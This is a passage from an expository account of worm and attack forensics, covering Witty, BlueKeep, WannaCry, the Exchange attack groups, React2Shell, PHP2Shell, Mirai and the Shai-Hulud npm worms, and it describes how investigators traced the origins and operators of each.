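Graham also had evidence that did not depend on the layout of the Army's networks. Witty gave each packet a random length between 768 and 1,280 bytes. If this was longer than the packet that had infected the machine, the worm filled the extra space with whatever was in the machine's memory. Each victim's packets therefore began with bytes copied from its attacker, and the longer ones ended with bytes from its own memory. Graham could trace lines of infection by comparing these bytes, without reconstructing any random numbers.

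The program that launched the worm sent packets of only 647 bytes, so each machine it infected directly had to add at least 121 bytes of its own. All of that machine's descendants carried the same 121 bytes. Graham found only two versions of these bytes, whereas a hit list of a hundred machines should have left about a hundred. One of the two machines that the versions came from was the ancestor of 95% of all later infections. The worm passed through its first four generations within a third of a second and was already several generations old when the UCSD telescope first recorded a packet from it.

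This also counts against prior control, because if the attacker had started the worm separately on each machine, each would have had its own leftover bytes. It does not rule out forgery. Graham suggested checking whether sensors that watched larger blocks caught the worm earlier, as they should have. The UCSD data show how quickly sensors should have caught it for each block size. The test would require the Army's sensor records.

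Graham was not neutral. According to Errata Security's *Witty 10 Years Later* (2014), he had created the vulnerable product, reviewed the faulty code, and spent months apologising to customers, including the Army. But anyone with a full recording of the outbreak can check the leftover bytes, and Paxson has since accepted that the Army's sensors explain the early infections.

The tree could still contain errors. A victim that received a packet too short to include its attacker's own bytes looks as if an earlier machine infected it, which places it closer to the root than it was.

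### The machine that launched the worm

Kumar and colleagues also found one machine that sent copies of Witty but did not follow the worm's random number sequence. Its packets were all the same size, and it tried only addresses of one restricted form. It appeared very near the start of the recording, though not before the worm did. They concluded that it was patient zero, running the attacker's launching program rather than the worm. Its address belonged to a European retail internet provider, and they passed the address on to law enforcement.

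The 2014 correction left this identification intact but overturned one inference drawn from it. None of the victims had an address of the restricted form, so the researchers assumed that patient zero had attacked a hit list before it began scanning. But if sensors were monitoring whole blocks of addresses, patient zero didn't need a list, because a packet sent to an empty address could infect a sensor it passed.

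An address also does not identify a person. Kumar and colleagues point out that attackers can hide by working through a chain of computers they have broken into.

### Tracing by time of arrival

Both reconstructions of Witty relied on peculiarities of its code that another worm might not share. *Worm evolution tracking via timing analysis* (Rajab, Monrose and Terzis, 2005) used only the times when infected machines first appeared at a telescope. These times give the order of infection but not who infected whom.

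The order is reliable as long as the telescope usually detects one victim before the next machine is infected. In *Network Forensics and Next Generation Internet Attacks*, Rajab describes a worm that sends 350 probes a second to random addresses and has 12,000 vulnerable targets. One infected machine takes about 17 minutes to infect another, while 300 machines together take about 3.5 seconds. A /8 telescope needs 3.4 seconds to have a 99% chance of detecting a new victim, so the order should start to become unreliable after roughly 300 infections. This fits the researchers' finding that they could identify the first few hundred machines with more than 80% accuracy. A /16 is again too small, and Rajab calls its view of the sequence "completely useless".

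These figures are based on the assumption that the worm picks addresses evenly and that infected machines scan at similar speeds. A machine that scans slowly takes longer to hit the telescope, so it appears to have been infected later than it was.

Rajab and colleagues also looked for hit lists. Machines on such a list should appear in quick succession, after which the gaps between new arrivals suddenly change. In a simulated outbreak with a list of 100 targets, they found this change at about the hundredth machine. Applied to Witty, the method suggested a hit list of about 80 machines, 80% of them in the same /16. The method had found a real group that the worm infected unusually fast. But the sensors produced the same pattern a hit list would, and arrival times alone could not distinguish the two.

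### Random moonwalks

Investigators with records of traffic inside a network can trace a worm without knowing anything about its code. In *Worm Origin Identification Using Random Moonwalks* (2005), Xie, Sekar and colleagues proposed a way to do this using only the sender, recipient and times of each flow (one communication between two machines).

A "moonwalk" starts at a randomly chosen flow and goes backwards in time. If that flow went from machine B to machine C, the program next picks at random one of the flows that reached B shortly before. The walk continues until there is no such flow or it reaches a set length. The program repeats this thousands of times and counts how often the walks pass through each flow. Much of the later traffic in a worm outbreak descends from a few early infections, so the flows that carried those infections should have the highest counts. Ordinary computers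 mostly contact servers and receive few flows themselves, so walks through normal traffic tend to end quickly.

Xie (2005), in *A Spatiotemporal Event Correlation Approach to Computer Security*, tested the method on four hours of traffic between 8,040 machines at a university, about 1.4 million flows. Xie added the traffic of simulated worms, which infected about 800 machines in most runs. After 10,000 walks, seven or eight of the ten flows with the highest counts had infected a new machine, although only about one in 2,000 of all flows had done so.

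Xie then compared the method with a hypothetical investigator who knew exactly which machines were infected and picked 100 flows between them at random. Very few of these flows had caused an infection, because most of a worm's traffic goes to machines that are already infected or cannot be infected. When infected machines sent a probe every 10 to 30 seconds, more than half of the 100 flows that the walks visited most often had caused an infection. Investigators can therefore learn much less about who infected whom from a list of infected machines than from a record of their contacts.

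The university's network also had a computer infected with a variant of the Blaster worm. It sent up to 72 flows a second but infected no other machines. In a test with a slow simulated worm that sent one probe every 50 seconds, ordinary flows into the Blaster machine were among the 60 flows with the highest counts. When Xie drew these 60 flows as a graph, there was a large tree of infections below the simulated worm's true origin but not below the Blaster machine. An investigator can use this difference to tell a busy scanner from the source of an outbreak.

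Moonwalks need a nearly complete record of who contacted whom. The main tests used simulated worms and left out all traffic to and from the rest of the internet. Rajab objects that the method can reconstruct an outbreak only on a local scale. Xie estimated that records kept by the fifty best-connected networks would cover about 90% of the paths across the internet, but these networks would have to agree to share them. *Forensic Analysis for Epidemic Attacks in Federated Networks*, by Xie, Sekar and colleagues, describes a scheme to make sharing easier, in which any two networks exchange only the traffic records that both already hold.

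## Decoy machines and attacks that were not worms: BlueKeep, Exchange, React2Shell

Witty was easy to study because every packet held the whole worm. Most attacks travel over TCP, so a passive telescope never receives the exploit. To record it, investigators need a decoy machine (honeypot), a computer set up to be attacked. As with a telescope, almost everything it records is a scan or an attack.

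### How far decoys let an attacker get

The simplest decoy only accepts connections and saves whatever the other side sends first. Completing a connection confirms that the sender's address is genuine. Other decoys imitate a particular program, such as a web server, but contain no flaw to exploit. A vulnerable decoy runs the real software, including the flaw.

| Set-up | What it records | What it leaves open |
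|---|---|---|
| Passive telescope | Source, target, port and time of each TCP probe | Which exploit would have followed |
| Telescope that answers | The first data the sender transmits, often the exploit | Whether the exploit works |
| Imitation of a program | A longer exchange with the attacker | Whether the exploit works |
| Vulnerable decoy | Whether the exploit works, the payload, and what the machine does next | How often the exploit works on ordinary machines |

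A vulnerable decoy allows the most direct test for a worm. If the payload makes the decoy scan for other machines and attack them with the same exploit, without anyone sending it commands, the payload is a worm. The operators have to restrict the decoy's outgoing traffic so that it doesn't harm anyone, but if they block all of it, a payload that needs to download its main part may never start scanning. They also have to leave the decoy running long enough. CodeRedII waited a day before it began to scan, so an operator who wiped the decoy after a few hours would have missed the scanning.

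Decoys also have few addresses. A single machine infected with Code Red would have taken about twelve years on average to hit a given address. With all 359,000 infected machines scanning at once, that address would have received a probe about every 18 minutes. A decoy is therefore likely to catch a randomly scanning worm only after it has infected many machines, so the first attack on a decoy is poor evidence of when an outbreak began.

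### BlueKeep and the worm that everyone expected

BlueKeep is a flaw in Remote Desktop, the Windows service for using a computer from a distance. Microsoft patched it on 14 May 2019. A worm could use the flaw to spread, and the US National Security Agency issued a rare warning about it. In August, Microsoft's *Protect against BlueKeep* (2019) counted more than 400,000 machines that such a worm might be able to attack. According to Kopriva's *Did the recent malicious BlueKeep campaign have any positive impact* (2019), "pretty much everyone in the security community" expected a worm.

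Kevin Beaumont, the British security researcher who named BlueKeep, set up decoys around the world that exposed only the Remote Desktop port, 3389. Security Boulevard's *BlueKeep Panic as RCE RDP Exploit Floods the Net* (2019) quotes his account. One decoy crashed and restarted on 23 October, and over the following weeks all the others except one in Australia did the same, usually several times. TechTarget's *First BlueKeep attacks in the wild may be dark portents* reports that Beaumont could count 66 crashes by the time he realised what was happening, on 2 November.

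Unattended machines on several continents were failing within days of each other, apparently through a flaw that a worm could use. Beaumont asked for help from Marcus Hutchins, a researcher at the security company Kryptos Logic who had played a large part in stopping the WannaCry worm two years earlier. Hutchins at first suspected another worm. iTnews' *Researchers spot BlueKeep worm hitting honeypots* reported the worm as fact and described the program on the decoys as "delivered by the worm".

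### The evidence against a BlueKeep worm

Beaumont gave Kryptos Logic a crash dump, a copy of part of a machine's memory that Windows saves when it crashes. Kryptos Logic's *BlueKeep (CVE 2019-0708) exploitation spotted in the wild* (2019) reports that the dump held more than 19,000 memory blocks of a kind that normally numbers fewer than 100, a sign that someone had filled memory deliberately to make an exploit work. The dump also contained the attacker's code, which matched the BlueKeep exploit in Metasploit, a free toolkit that security testers use to try out break-ins. Even an arbitrary marker that the toolkit's programmers had chosen was unchanged.

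The match showed that the attacker had used a public tool, but anybody could have built that tool into a worm. The payload was more informative. It was a series of short scripts, each downloading the next, and the last one fetched a program that mines cryptocurrency for the attacker. The researchers found nothing in the payload that would attack other machines.

Kryptos Logic also looked for the scanning that a worm's victims would produce. Its data showed no surge of indiscriminate probes to the Remote Desktop port, such as WannaCry had caused on the port it attacked. The company concluded that a "low-level actor" had probably scanned the internet and attacked the vulnerable machines with ready-made tools.

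Five days after Beaumont's announcement, Microsoft reached the same conclusion and attributed the attacks to human operators. It found that the main program on the victims' machines contacted the same control server as a September coin-mining campaign that had not used BlueKeep. The same people had probably added a new exploit to their existing operation. A worm's author could also have run the earlier campaign, but the shared server and a payload that didn't spread together leave little reason to suspect a worm.

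Microsoft also saw crashes of the Remote Desktop service on its customers' machines rise from about 10 to 100 a day, starting on 6 September, the day the Metasploit exploit came out. A second type of crash began to increase on 9 October. If the exploit caused these crashes, as Microsoft thought likely, people had been using it for weeks before the first decoy crashed.

Investigators learned about the attacks mostly from failed exploits, which crashed the machine. When the exploit worked, it installed the miner quietly, without a crash. The crashes also kept the payload from running on most of the decoys, so investigators couldn't do the most direct test, which was to watch whether it spread.

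The lack of a scanning surge may not rule out a worm. Jake Williams, another security specialist, saw a small rise in traffic to port 3389 that was "not consistent with a worm". ZDNet's report, reproduced in Nexus Decode's *BlueKeep attacks are happening, but it's not a worm* (2019), quotes his two explanations. Either there was no worm, or one existed but could not spread because too many machines had the patch or the exploit was too unreliable. The report adds that the attacks had crashed ten of Beaumont's eleven decoys.

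The growth model used for Code Red helps to choose between Williams's explanations. About 724,000 machines were still exposed, according to ITPro's *First mass BlueKeep exploitation spotted in the wild*. If a worm scanned as fast as Code Red, each infected machine would reach 6.7 of them an hour. If only one attempt in a hundred succeeded and the rest caused crashes, each infected machine would infect 0.067 others an hour. Over the ten days between the first decoy crash and Beaumont's announcement, the number of infected machines would still grow by a factor of about nine million if nothing held it back. The worm would have run out of machines to infect, and Windows machines everywhere would have been crashing. The estimate ignores the cleaning of infected machines, and this exploit may have been slower to deliver than Code Red's. Even so, an unreliable exploit alone doesn't convincingly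 explain how a worm could go unnoticed that long.

Beaumont said that nobody had made a reliable BlueKeep worm. Hutchins suggested that attackers had held back for months because nobody wanted to draw attention by going first. The news doesn't seem to have persuaded many owners to secure their machines. Kopriva found that, among machines answering on port 3389, the vulnerable share fell at much the same rate before and after the news.

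### WannaCry and the missing emails

Investigators had made the opposite mistake in May 2017, when WannaCry, a program that encrypted files and demanded a ransom, hit organisations around the world in a single day, including many English hospitals. Early accounts attributed the attack to email because criminals usually delivered ransomware in attachments at the time, and in any large organisation somebody will have opened a suspicious message that week.

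Researchers searched for the emails but did not find them. Those who took the program apart found a component that looked for other Windows machines, on the local network and at random internet addresses, and used an exploit called EternalBlue to break into them through a flaw in Windows file sharing. WannaCry was a worm, so an infected machine could attack others without its user doing anything.

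In both cases people first assumed the kind of attack they already had in mind, ransomware sent by email in 2017 and another WannaCry in 2019. Investigators could test the two explanations of WannaCry. If it arrived by email, each organisation should have received a message, and computers that nobody used for mail should have escaped unless the program reached them another way. If it was a worm, machines with no user should have been infected too, and the infected machines should have been sending probes. The mistake also affected the advice people received, because telling staff not to open attachments does not protect a computer with an exposed file-sharing service.

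### Ten groups in the Exchange attacks

BlueKeep's decoys seem to have caught one group of attackers, whereas many groups attacked Microsoft's Exchange mail server in March 2021. The number of Exchange attacks grew exponentially for a time without a worm. ESET's *Exchange servers under siege from at least 10 APT groups* (2021) counted more than 5,000 affected servers. "APT" stands for advanced persistent threat, the security industry's term for a skilled group, often working for a government, that stays in its victims' systems for a long time.

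ESET, a Slovak security company, took its evidence from its own customers' servers. Its full report, on its news site WeLiveSecurity, explains how it told the groups apart. On each server, the attackers first left a web shell, a hidden page that lets an intruder run commands through a browser. Because every group did this, ESET looked mainly at what they did next.

Investigators could first separate the attackers by when they broke in. Microsoft released its patch on 2 March. A group called Tick had broken into a company in East Asia on 28 February, LuckyMouse and Calypso followed on 1 March, and the Winnti Group got in a few hours before the patch. These groups must have already had the exploit, since they could not have worked it out by studying the patch. The day after the patch, many more groups began to scan for Exchange servers and break into them in large numbers.

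The programs that attackers installed through the web shells then linked some break-ins to groups that ESET had followed for years. Tick left a backdoor much like its earlier ones. At one of the Winnti Group's victims, the malware contacted a domain the group had used before. Tonto Team installed a version of Bisonal, a remote-control program it had been using for more than a decade.

The names of the web shells were less reliable. One set of attackers, which ESET could not link to any known group, targeted around 650 servers in three days and always used the same web shell name and location. But in another set of break-ins, one victim's web shell had the same name as one of Calypso's, and another victim's had the same name as the one used against the 650 servers. Sorting victims by file name alone would have grouped together attackers that ESET treated as separate.

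Even a distinctive tool can lose its value as evidence. Only the Winnti Group had ShadowPad, another backdoor, until the end of 2019, but by 2021 at least five other groups had it. ESET therefore could not conclude who had put ShadowPad on those two victims' systems.

ESET also acknowledged that some groups might have taken over web shells left by others instead of using the exploit themselves. In some cases several groups were active in the same organisation, so attackers could have entered it by more than one route. The total number of groups is also uncertain, because security companies give the same attackers different names. Packet Storm's *Vexing Mystery Surrounds 0 Day Attacks On Exchange Servers* notes that three groups named by FireEye may or may not have been among those ESET counted.

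The uncertainty about the exact number doesn't weaken the case against a single worm. A worm's copies would have left the same program on server after server, but ESET found different backdoors that contacted different control servers. Their operators mostly wanted to spy, apart from one group that mined cryptocurrency. A map of the victims would not have helped, because ESET thought it probably just showed where its customers ran vulnerable servers.

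### React2Shell at two answering telescopes

ESET could examine servers after a break-in, but researchers without such access can try to group attackers by what they send. React2Shell, disclosed on 3 December 2025, is a flaw in React Server Components, software that many websites use to build their pages. Singh, Yadav and colleagues studied the attacks on it from India that month in *Internet-Scale Measurement of React2Shell Exploitation Using an Active Network Telescope* (2026).

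The researchers used two blocks of unused addresses at separate sites, one of 511 and one of 124. Their system answered every TCP connection request and recorded the traffic for five seconds, long enough to capture the first data. A program then undid any encoding or compression and searched the data for three features that the exploit needed. Each feature can turn up in harmless traffic, so they counted a connection as an attack only if it contained all three.

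The first attack arrived just before 6 a.m. Indian time on 5 December, from an address in the Netherlands. The same address reached the second site about five minutes later. This address stayed active all month, attacked every address at both sites, and made 169,301 connections to the larger one, roughly a sixth of all the attacks there. On the busiest day, 19 December, the larger site recorded 88,197 attacks.

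The larger site recorded 735 attacking addresses and the smaller one 584, all but 43 of which also appeared at the larger site. Daily counts at the two sites had a correlation of 0.87. The researchers left out three days when the smaller site lost data and three when a single American address flooded it. The overlap was far greater than among the UCSD, Dutch and cloud telescopes, where fewer than one address in a hundred appeared at all three. That comparison covered every kind of scanning, while most of the React2Shell attackers were apparently trying addresses across large parts of the internet.

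Singh and colleagues grouped these addresses in three ways, one of which was by country. The Netherlands sent about 37% of the traffic. Bulgaria was fourth with 6.7%, all from one address, so a country's share of the traffic is a poor guide to how many attackers it contains.

They also grouped the addresses by autonomous system, a network or set of networks under one operator, such as an internet provider or a hosting company. The 735 addresses belonged to 239 autonomous systems. New addresses kept appearing, faster in the third week, while the number of autonomous systems levelled off earlier. The researchers inferred that the attackers were making heavier use of providers they already had. A worm could also produce this pattern, because web servers are concentrated at hosting companies and a worm that infected them would keep finding new victims there.

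The most useful grouping came from the payloads, many of which contained instructions for the victim machine to contact another server, usually at a numerical address. For the seven countries where the researchers could match attackers with such servers, the breakdown lists at most 40 servers. If the attackers had been infected machines that handed out their own copies, as Morris's worm did, there should have been about as many servers as attackers. The low number of servers is evidence against that kind of worm, though a worm can also fetch its code from a central site.

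The servers are weaker evidence of how many groups were at work. Attackers in different countries often relied on servers in the same few places, with almost 63% of the traffic of this kind directed to the Netherlands, but many unconnected criminals rent machines from the same Dutch hosting companies. The researchers could not identify a server for some attackers, including the one in Bulgaria, so the grouping leaves them out. The study describes the first two addresses as probably uncoordinated, yet its conclusion refers to "automated and coordinated probing". The data clearly show automation, but establishing coordination would need stronger evidence, such as attackers in several networks using the same individual server.

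The small number of sources is also evidence against a large worm. A machine scanning at random at Code Red's speed would take about nine days on average to reach one of the 511 addresses. If 10,000 infected machines had scanned at random at that rate for a week, the larger site would have recorded more than 5,000 of them. Machines infected by a smaller worm, or by one that avoided this block, could still have been among the 735 sources. Singh and colleagues did not report checking whether any of the attacking machines had been compromised through React2Shell.

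### PHP2Shell and the difference between an attempt and a break-in

In October 2026 a leak revealed two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. Attackers could exploit either flaw without a password. Patches followed on 21 October. The next day, attempts numbered in the millions, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had succeeded, according to *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* (Constantin, 2026).

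Many of the exploits in circulation worked in laboratories but failed on ordinary servers, because a standard Windows and Linux protection places programs at unpredictable positions in memory. *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026) quotes a researcher who called many of them "garbage and nonfunctional". Hutchins, by then at the security company Expel, noted that some firms used "exploitation" for skilled break-ins at chosen targets and others for any attempt that reached their sensors, whether or not it could work.

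Sophos retracted a report of a successful attack. Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, withdrew its claim that a break-in at a European government agency was linked to the flaws because it could not confirm the link, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. In both cases an attempt and a victim were close together in time, which is weak evidence that the attempt caused the break-in when almost every web server is receiving attempts.

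Simple decoys could not show whether a worm was spreading. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) describes the first 48 hours on one company's decoys, which imitated web servers but could not be compromised. OffSeq recorded nine attacking addresses and sorted them by the form of their requests. Five used the PHP feature that both flaws depend on. The other four sent very large requests that could exhaust a server's memory, and OffSeq was less confident that these were attacks on the new flaws. This affects the timeline because the earliest request, about sixteen hours before the patch, came from one of those four.

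Vulnerable decoys gave clearer evidence. Adel Karimi, who works on security at the AI company Perplexity, ran servers with a flawed version of PHP. On 24 October attackers got 35 commands to run on them, and Karimi could match each captured request to the process it started. The commands came from two addresses, but Karimi did not treat the addresses as two attackers (Constantin 2026, *PHP2Shell flaws exploited*). The commands tried to contact outside servers, but Karimi recorded no download of malware. His servers handled requests in a way that made the exploit easier to use, so his results show that it could work, but not how often it would succeed elsewhere.

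GreyNoise had similar results from a larger network of sensors. By 28 October, its *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) listed 414 attacking addresses, 209,276 attempts and two confirmed successes, both from one address in Germany. Each time, the decoy's web server tried to connect back to the attacker's machine and then paused for five seconds, probably because the attacker was checking that commands ran. The decoy received nothing that would make it attack other machines.

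The two successes GreyNoise recorded in 209,276 attempts don't give a success rate, because only some of its sensors had the flaw. The number of attempts doesn't measure the size of an outbreak either. The number of attacking addresses depended mostly on how much each observer could see. OffSeq counted nine in two days, GreyNoise counted 414, and the Delft Threat Intelligence Lab in the Netherlands had counted more than 600 by 26 October. Some of these addresses belonged to botnets, including one running Mirai, and may have been attacking the PHP flaws without having been infected through them.

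### One AI framework, many operators

ESET's method depended on groups having their own tools, and AI may make that less common. The AI-assisted attacks that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 mainly used Artex, a framework for testers who attack clients' systems with permission. According to Martin, the agency thought the tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but gave a typical attacker no capability that was previously out of reach. Attackers ran the tools on cheap open models or bought access to commercial models from illegal resellers.

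If dozens of groups use Artex, its characteristic requests don't identify an operator, just as the Metasploit code on Beaumont's decoys didn't. Agents may also vary their steps from one target to the next, which could make one operator look like several.

But agents may reveal more than earlier tools did. Moses, who writes on security for Amazon, reports that between 3 October and 5 November 2026, Amazon's decoy network, MadPot, received requests from Artex agents that contained the agents' operating memory from criminal campaigns. Such records could in principle link separate attacks to one campaign, as the backdoors ESET found did, even when the software was the same. Attackers who knew that decoys collect these records could remove or falsify them.

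### When attacks begin before the announcement

Investigators have often used the time between a flaw's announcement and the first attacks to work out who was attacking. The table gives this gap for the main cases. Earlier attacks may have gone unrecorded, so the true gaps may be shorter.

| Attack | Announcement of the flaw | First recorded attack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | June 2001 | July 2001 | 24 days |
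| SQL Slammer | July 2002 | January 2003 | About 6 months |
| Witty | March 2004 | March 2004 | 1 day |
| BlueKeep | May 2019 | October 2019, at Beaumont's decoys | 162 days |
| Exchange | March 2021 | January 2021 | 58 days before the announcement |
| React2Shell | December 2025 | December 2025, at the Indian telescopes | About 2 days |
| PHP2Shell | October 2026 | October 2026 | 4 days before the announcement |

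The gap between a flaw's disclosure and the first attacks has not shrunk steadily, since Witty's creator needed only a day in 2004, but gaps as long as BlueKeep's have become hard to count on. With BlueKeep, investigators had five months to set up decoys, a public exploit to compare with the crash dump, and only one main campaign to deal with. When attackers start within hours of each other, their traffic overlaps from the beginning.

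A short gap also makes records from before the announcement more valuable. Amazon recorded a PHP2Shell attempt on 17 October, before the flaws were public. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the start of mass activity to shortly after the patches. OffSeq could show that a request field central to the attacks never appeared on its decoys in the six weeks before 20 October. A decoy set up after the announcement has no such baseline.

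Payloads are also least informative in the early days, because the later stages, where ESET found its best evidence, have not yet happened. On GreyNoise's decoys, the first successful exploit came a week after the first PHP2Shell activity. Until an exploit succeeds on a decoy, nobody can observe whether the payload would spread.

Attackers can use that time as well. Hutchins told Greig that someone had built a scanner that could recognise unpatched PHP servers remotely, and that several groups probably had lists of them ready. On 22 October more than 41 million PHP services were still running affected versions. If a reliable exploit appeared, a group with such a list could attack its targets within minutes. Telescopes would record almost nothing, because nobody would need to probe empty addresses, and the victims would be compromised almost simultaneously, like the Army's sensors in the Witty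 outbreak. An attacker could also release a worm on the same list. To tell the worm from the group's own attacks, investigators would have to look at where each attack came from and what the program did after it got into a vulnerable decoy.

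## Botnets and package worms, which mix self-spreading with central control

The Mirai botnet of 2016 was partly a worm and partly a campaign that its operators ran from a few servers. It took over home routers, security cameras and video recorders and used them to flood websites with traffic. In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues tracked it for seven months and used its source code, which someone published on a hacking forum on 30 September 2016, to work out how it spread.

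### How Mirai found and infected devices

A device infected with Mirai, or bot, sent probes to random addresses on two ports used for telnet. If a device answered, the bot tried ten pairs of usernames and passwords from a built-in list of 62, many of them factory settings that owners had never changed. When a pair worked, the bot sent the device's address and password to a report server. A separate program called the loader, rather than the bot, then logged in to the device, found out what kind of system it ran, and made it download a suitable copy of Mirai. The new bot then began scanning too and waited for orders from a command server.

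Mirai was like a worm in that infected devices found the next victims and nobody had to act at each step. But every infection went through the operators' loader. If they had switched off the loader or the report server, the bots would have kept guessing passwords without infecting anything. Code Red, by contrast, kept spreading without any help from its author.

The log of a single device could have supported either explanation. It would have shown failed logins from, for example, a stranger's camera, and soon afterwards a login from the loader. Across many such logs, an investigator would have traced the password guesses to thousands of earlier victims, but the logins that installed the program to only a few servers. With a botnet like this, investigators need to ask separately which machines find the victims and which infect them.

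### Measuring the botnet

Antonakakis and colleagues recorded Mirai's probes with a telescope of 4.7 million addresses run by Merit. They identified the probes by a signature in the sequence number, a 32-bit number in the first packet of a TCP connection. Computers normally choose this number at random, but Mirai used the target's address. The target's reply contains the number plus one, so a bot could recognise answers to its probes without keeping a list of what it had sent.

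An ordinary packet has a 1 in 2³² chance of having this property, so the researchers expected about 86 among the 370 billion packets they recorded. They found 116.2 billion. Before Mirai appeared, only three addresses had sent such packets. Two had sent five packets in total, and the third belonged to Team Cymru, a security organisation that regularly scans the internet.

The signature packets came from 55.4 million addresses, about 90 times the peak number of infected devices, because devices' addresses change. The researchers therefore counted only the addresses scanning at the start of each hour.

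To find out what the devices were, they used the replies Censys receives when it scans the internet. They accepted a reply only if it was collected within 20 minutes of Mirai probes from the same address, since a different device might have had the address earlier or later. They could identify the device in 31.5% of replies, and most of these were cameras, video recorders and routers.

Their decoys imitated vulnerable devices and downloaded whatever an attacker tried to install. The decoys blocked all other outgoing traffic, so the researchers could not watch a captured copy look for victims, but they had the source code to show how it did so. They combined the decoys' downloads with samples from the internet company Akamai and from VirusTotal, a public malware collection, and gathered 1,028 different Mirai programs in all.

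They could also check which machines had carried out the floods. Of 12,847 addresses that took part in an attack on the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs on 21 September 2016, 96.4% had also sent Mirai probes. For the October attack on Dyn, a company that directs users to websites such as Twitter and Netflix, the overlap was 71%, so other machines may also have taken part. Both percentages may be too high because machines' addresses can change.

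### The first twenty hours

On 1 August 2016, a single IP address at an American hosting company scanned for devices Mirai could target for a little over two hours. About 40 minutes after it stopped, 834 devices began scanning within one minute. Some 11,000 had joined within ten minutes and 64,500 within twenty hours.

The study puts Mirai's initial doubling time at about 75 minutes. At that rate, an outbreak starting from one infected device would have taken about twelve hours to reach 834. The operator probably used the two-hour scan to compile a hit list of vulnerable devices, then had the loader infect all of them. The continued rise over the next ten minutes may partly reflect a delay in detection, because a device sending five probes a second would take about three minutes to reach the telescope.

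Growth then slowed. If the number of bots had kept doubling every 75 minutes, it would have risen from 11,000 to 64,500 in just over three hours. Antonakakis and colleagues suggest that the devices were too weak to scan quickly, that password guessing seldom worked, or that the loader could not keep up. If the loader was the limit, it would have infected about the same number of devices each hour however many the bots reported, and the infection timeline would have resembled that of an outside attacker working at a steady pace.

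The botnet had between 200,000 and 300,000 devices for much of September. In late November a new variant began to attack a flaw in home routers, and the total briefly reached 600,000. By the end of February 2017 it had fallen to about 100,000. Deutsche Telekom patched its customers' routers soon after they failed in the November attacks.

### Many operators, one program

After the source code came out, other people set up their own Mirai botnets and competed for the same devices. Once installed, Mirai shut down the services it had used to get in and killed rival programs, including other versions of Mirai. Operators also attacked each other, and 47 of the 484 command-server addresses in the study were targets of Mirai floods.

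Variants that kept the original scanning code also kept its signature, so a telescope could not tell whose botnet a device belonged to. The researchers therefore extracted 67 domain names of command servers from the captured programs and used historical records to find the addresses each name had led to. They then looked for other names that had led to the same addresses, and repeated the search with those.

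This produced 33 groups with no servers in common, the largest with 112 domain names and 92 IP addresses. The researchers roughly estimated each botnet's size by counting how often customers of one large American internet provider looked up its domain names. The original botnet, which had attacked Krebs's site, led until early October and then lost ground to two newer ones. One of these attacked Dyn, and the other attacked a Liberian telephone company and was among the botnets that began exploiting the router flaw.

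The password lists provided a second line of evidence. The programs contained 48 different lists, and the researchers could arrange them in a family tree that began with the published list.

The number of groups is only a rough guide to the number of operators, and Antonakakis and colleagues say they could not conclusively link each group to a different operator. A careful operator could run two botnets on separate servers and appear as two groups. Unconnected operators who rented from the same hosting company could appear as one. Several groups attacked the same victims, which the researchers took as a hint of a common operator, although popular game servers attract many attackers.

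*Revisiting Mirai* (Ali, 2024) shows that a telescope can reveal more about individual bots. Each time Mirai starts, it picks two other values (a source port and a window size) and uses them in all its probes. If an address suddenly switches to a new pair, someone has probably reinfected the device. If two pairs alternate, two infected devices are probably sharing the address. Ali also recovered the seeds of Mirai's random number generator by trying possible values, much as researchers had done with Witty. These seeds depend on the time, so they indicate when an infection began, even if the first probe reached the telescope much later. Ali then used the original program's behaviour to look for newer strains that lack the sequence-number signature.

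### Worms that spread through software packages

All this work depended on Mirai's scanning, but a worm that spreads through trust does not need to scan. The Morris worm spread partly this way, using lists of machines that trusted each other, and the "contagion" worms that Staniford and colleagues warned of would not have scanned at all. The Shai-Hulud worm of September 2025 spread in much the same way through npm, the main registry of ready-made JavaScript code.

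Programmers install packages from npm, and each package may bring in many others. A package can include a script that runs as soon as someone installs it. To publish a new version, a package's maintainer needs a password or a token, a string of characters that a program can use in place of a password. Many developers keep such tokens on the same computer where they install other people's packages.

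CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, describes how the malicious code spread. The code searched a developer's computer for credentials, sent them to the attacker and posted them in a public repository, or project folder, on the code-hosting site GitHub. The repository's name included "Shai-Hulud". The code then logged in to npm as the developer, added itself to the developer's other packages and published them. Krebs on Security (2025) counted at least 187 infected packages on 16 September, and a week later CISA put the number at more than 500.

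Responders identified the malware as a worm mainly by reading its code. According to the security company Wiz, whenever the malware found another npm token on a victim's machine, it automatically published malicious versions of every package the token gave it access to.

The starting point is less certain. ReversingLabs, another security company, identified it as version 0.0.3 of the package rxnt-authentication, released at 17:58:50 UTC on 14 September, because that was the earliest infected release it could find. Kaspersky identified it as ngx-bootstrap 18.1.4. The malicious code in that release ran before installation, while in all later infected packages it ran afterwards, so Kaspersky reasoned that a person had prepared that release and the worm had produced the rest.

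A difference in how a package was made is better evidence that a person planted it than an early release date, because there may be an earlier release that nobody has found. But the attacker may have planted several packages. Wiz linked the outbreak to an earlier attack that stole GitHub tokens from users of Nx, a programming tool, and someone with many stolen tokens could have started the worm in several places.

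### Spreading without a server: November 2025

A second version appeared on 24 November. Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) lists 796 infected packages, with over 20 million downloads a week. The worm copied its file into as many as 100 of a victim's packages and published them, without contacting any server run by the attacker.

It also gave the attacker a means of central control by installing a standard GitHub tool on each compromised machine that lets an account holder run commands there remotely through GitHub. Datadog Security Labs found no sign that the attacker had used it. Removing the attacker's access would therefore not have affected the spread, unlike with Mirai.

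The worm published stolen data in GitHub repositories that all had the same description, so Datadog could count victims by searching a public archive of GitHub activity for that description. It found more than 14,000 repositories under more than 500 user accounts. The number of accounts is a minimum for the number of victims, because when the worm found no GitHub credentials on a machine, it searched for ones it had stolen from someone else and published the data under that person's account.

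Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido traced the outbreak to a malicious change in the code of a project called AsyncAPI, an explanation that fitted Datadog's timeline. Another affected company, PostHog, later reported that an attacker had obtained its npm token through a malicious change to PostHog's own code. Datadog concluded that the worm probably had several starting points, so investigators should not expect to find a single patient zero.

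### Published source code and copycats in 2026

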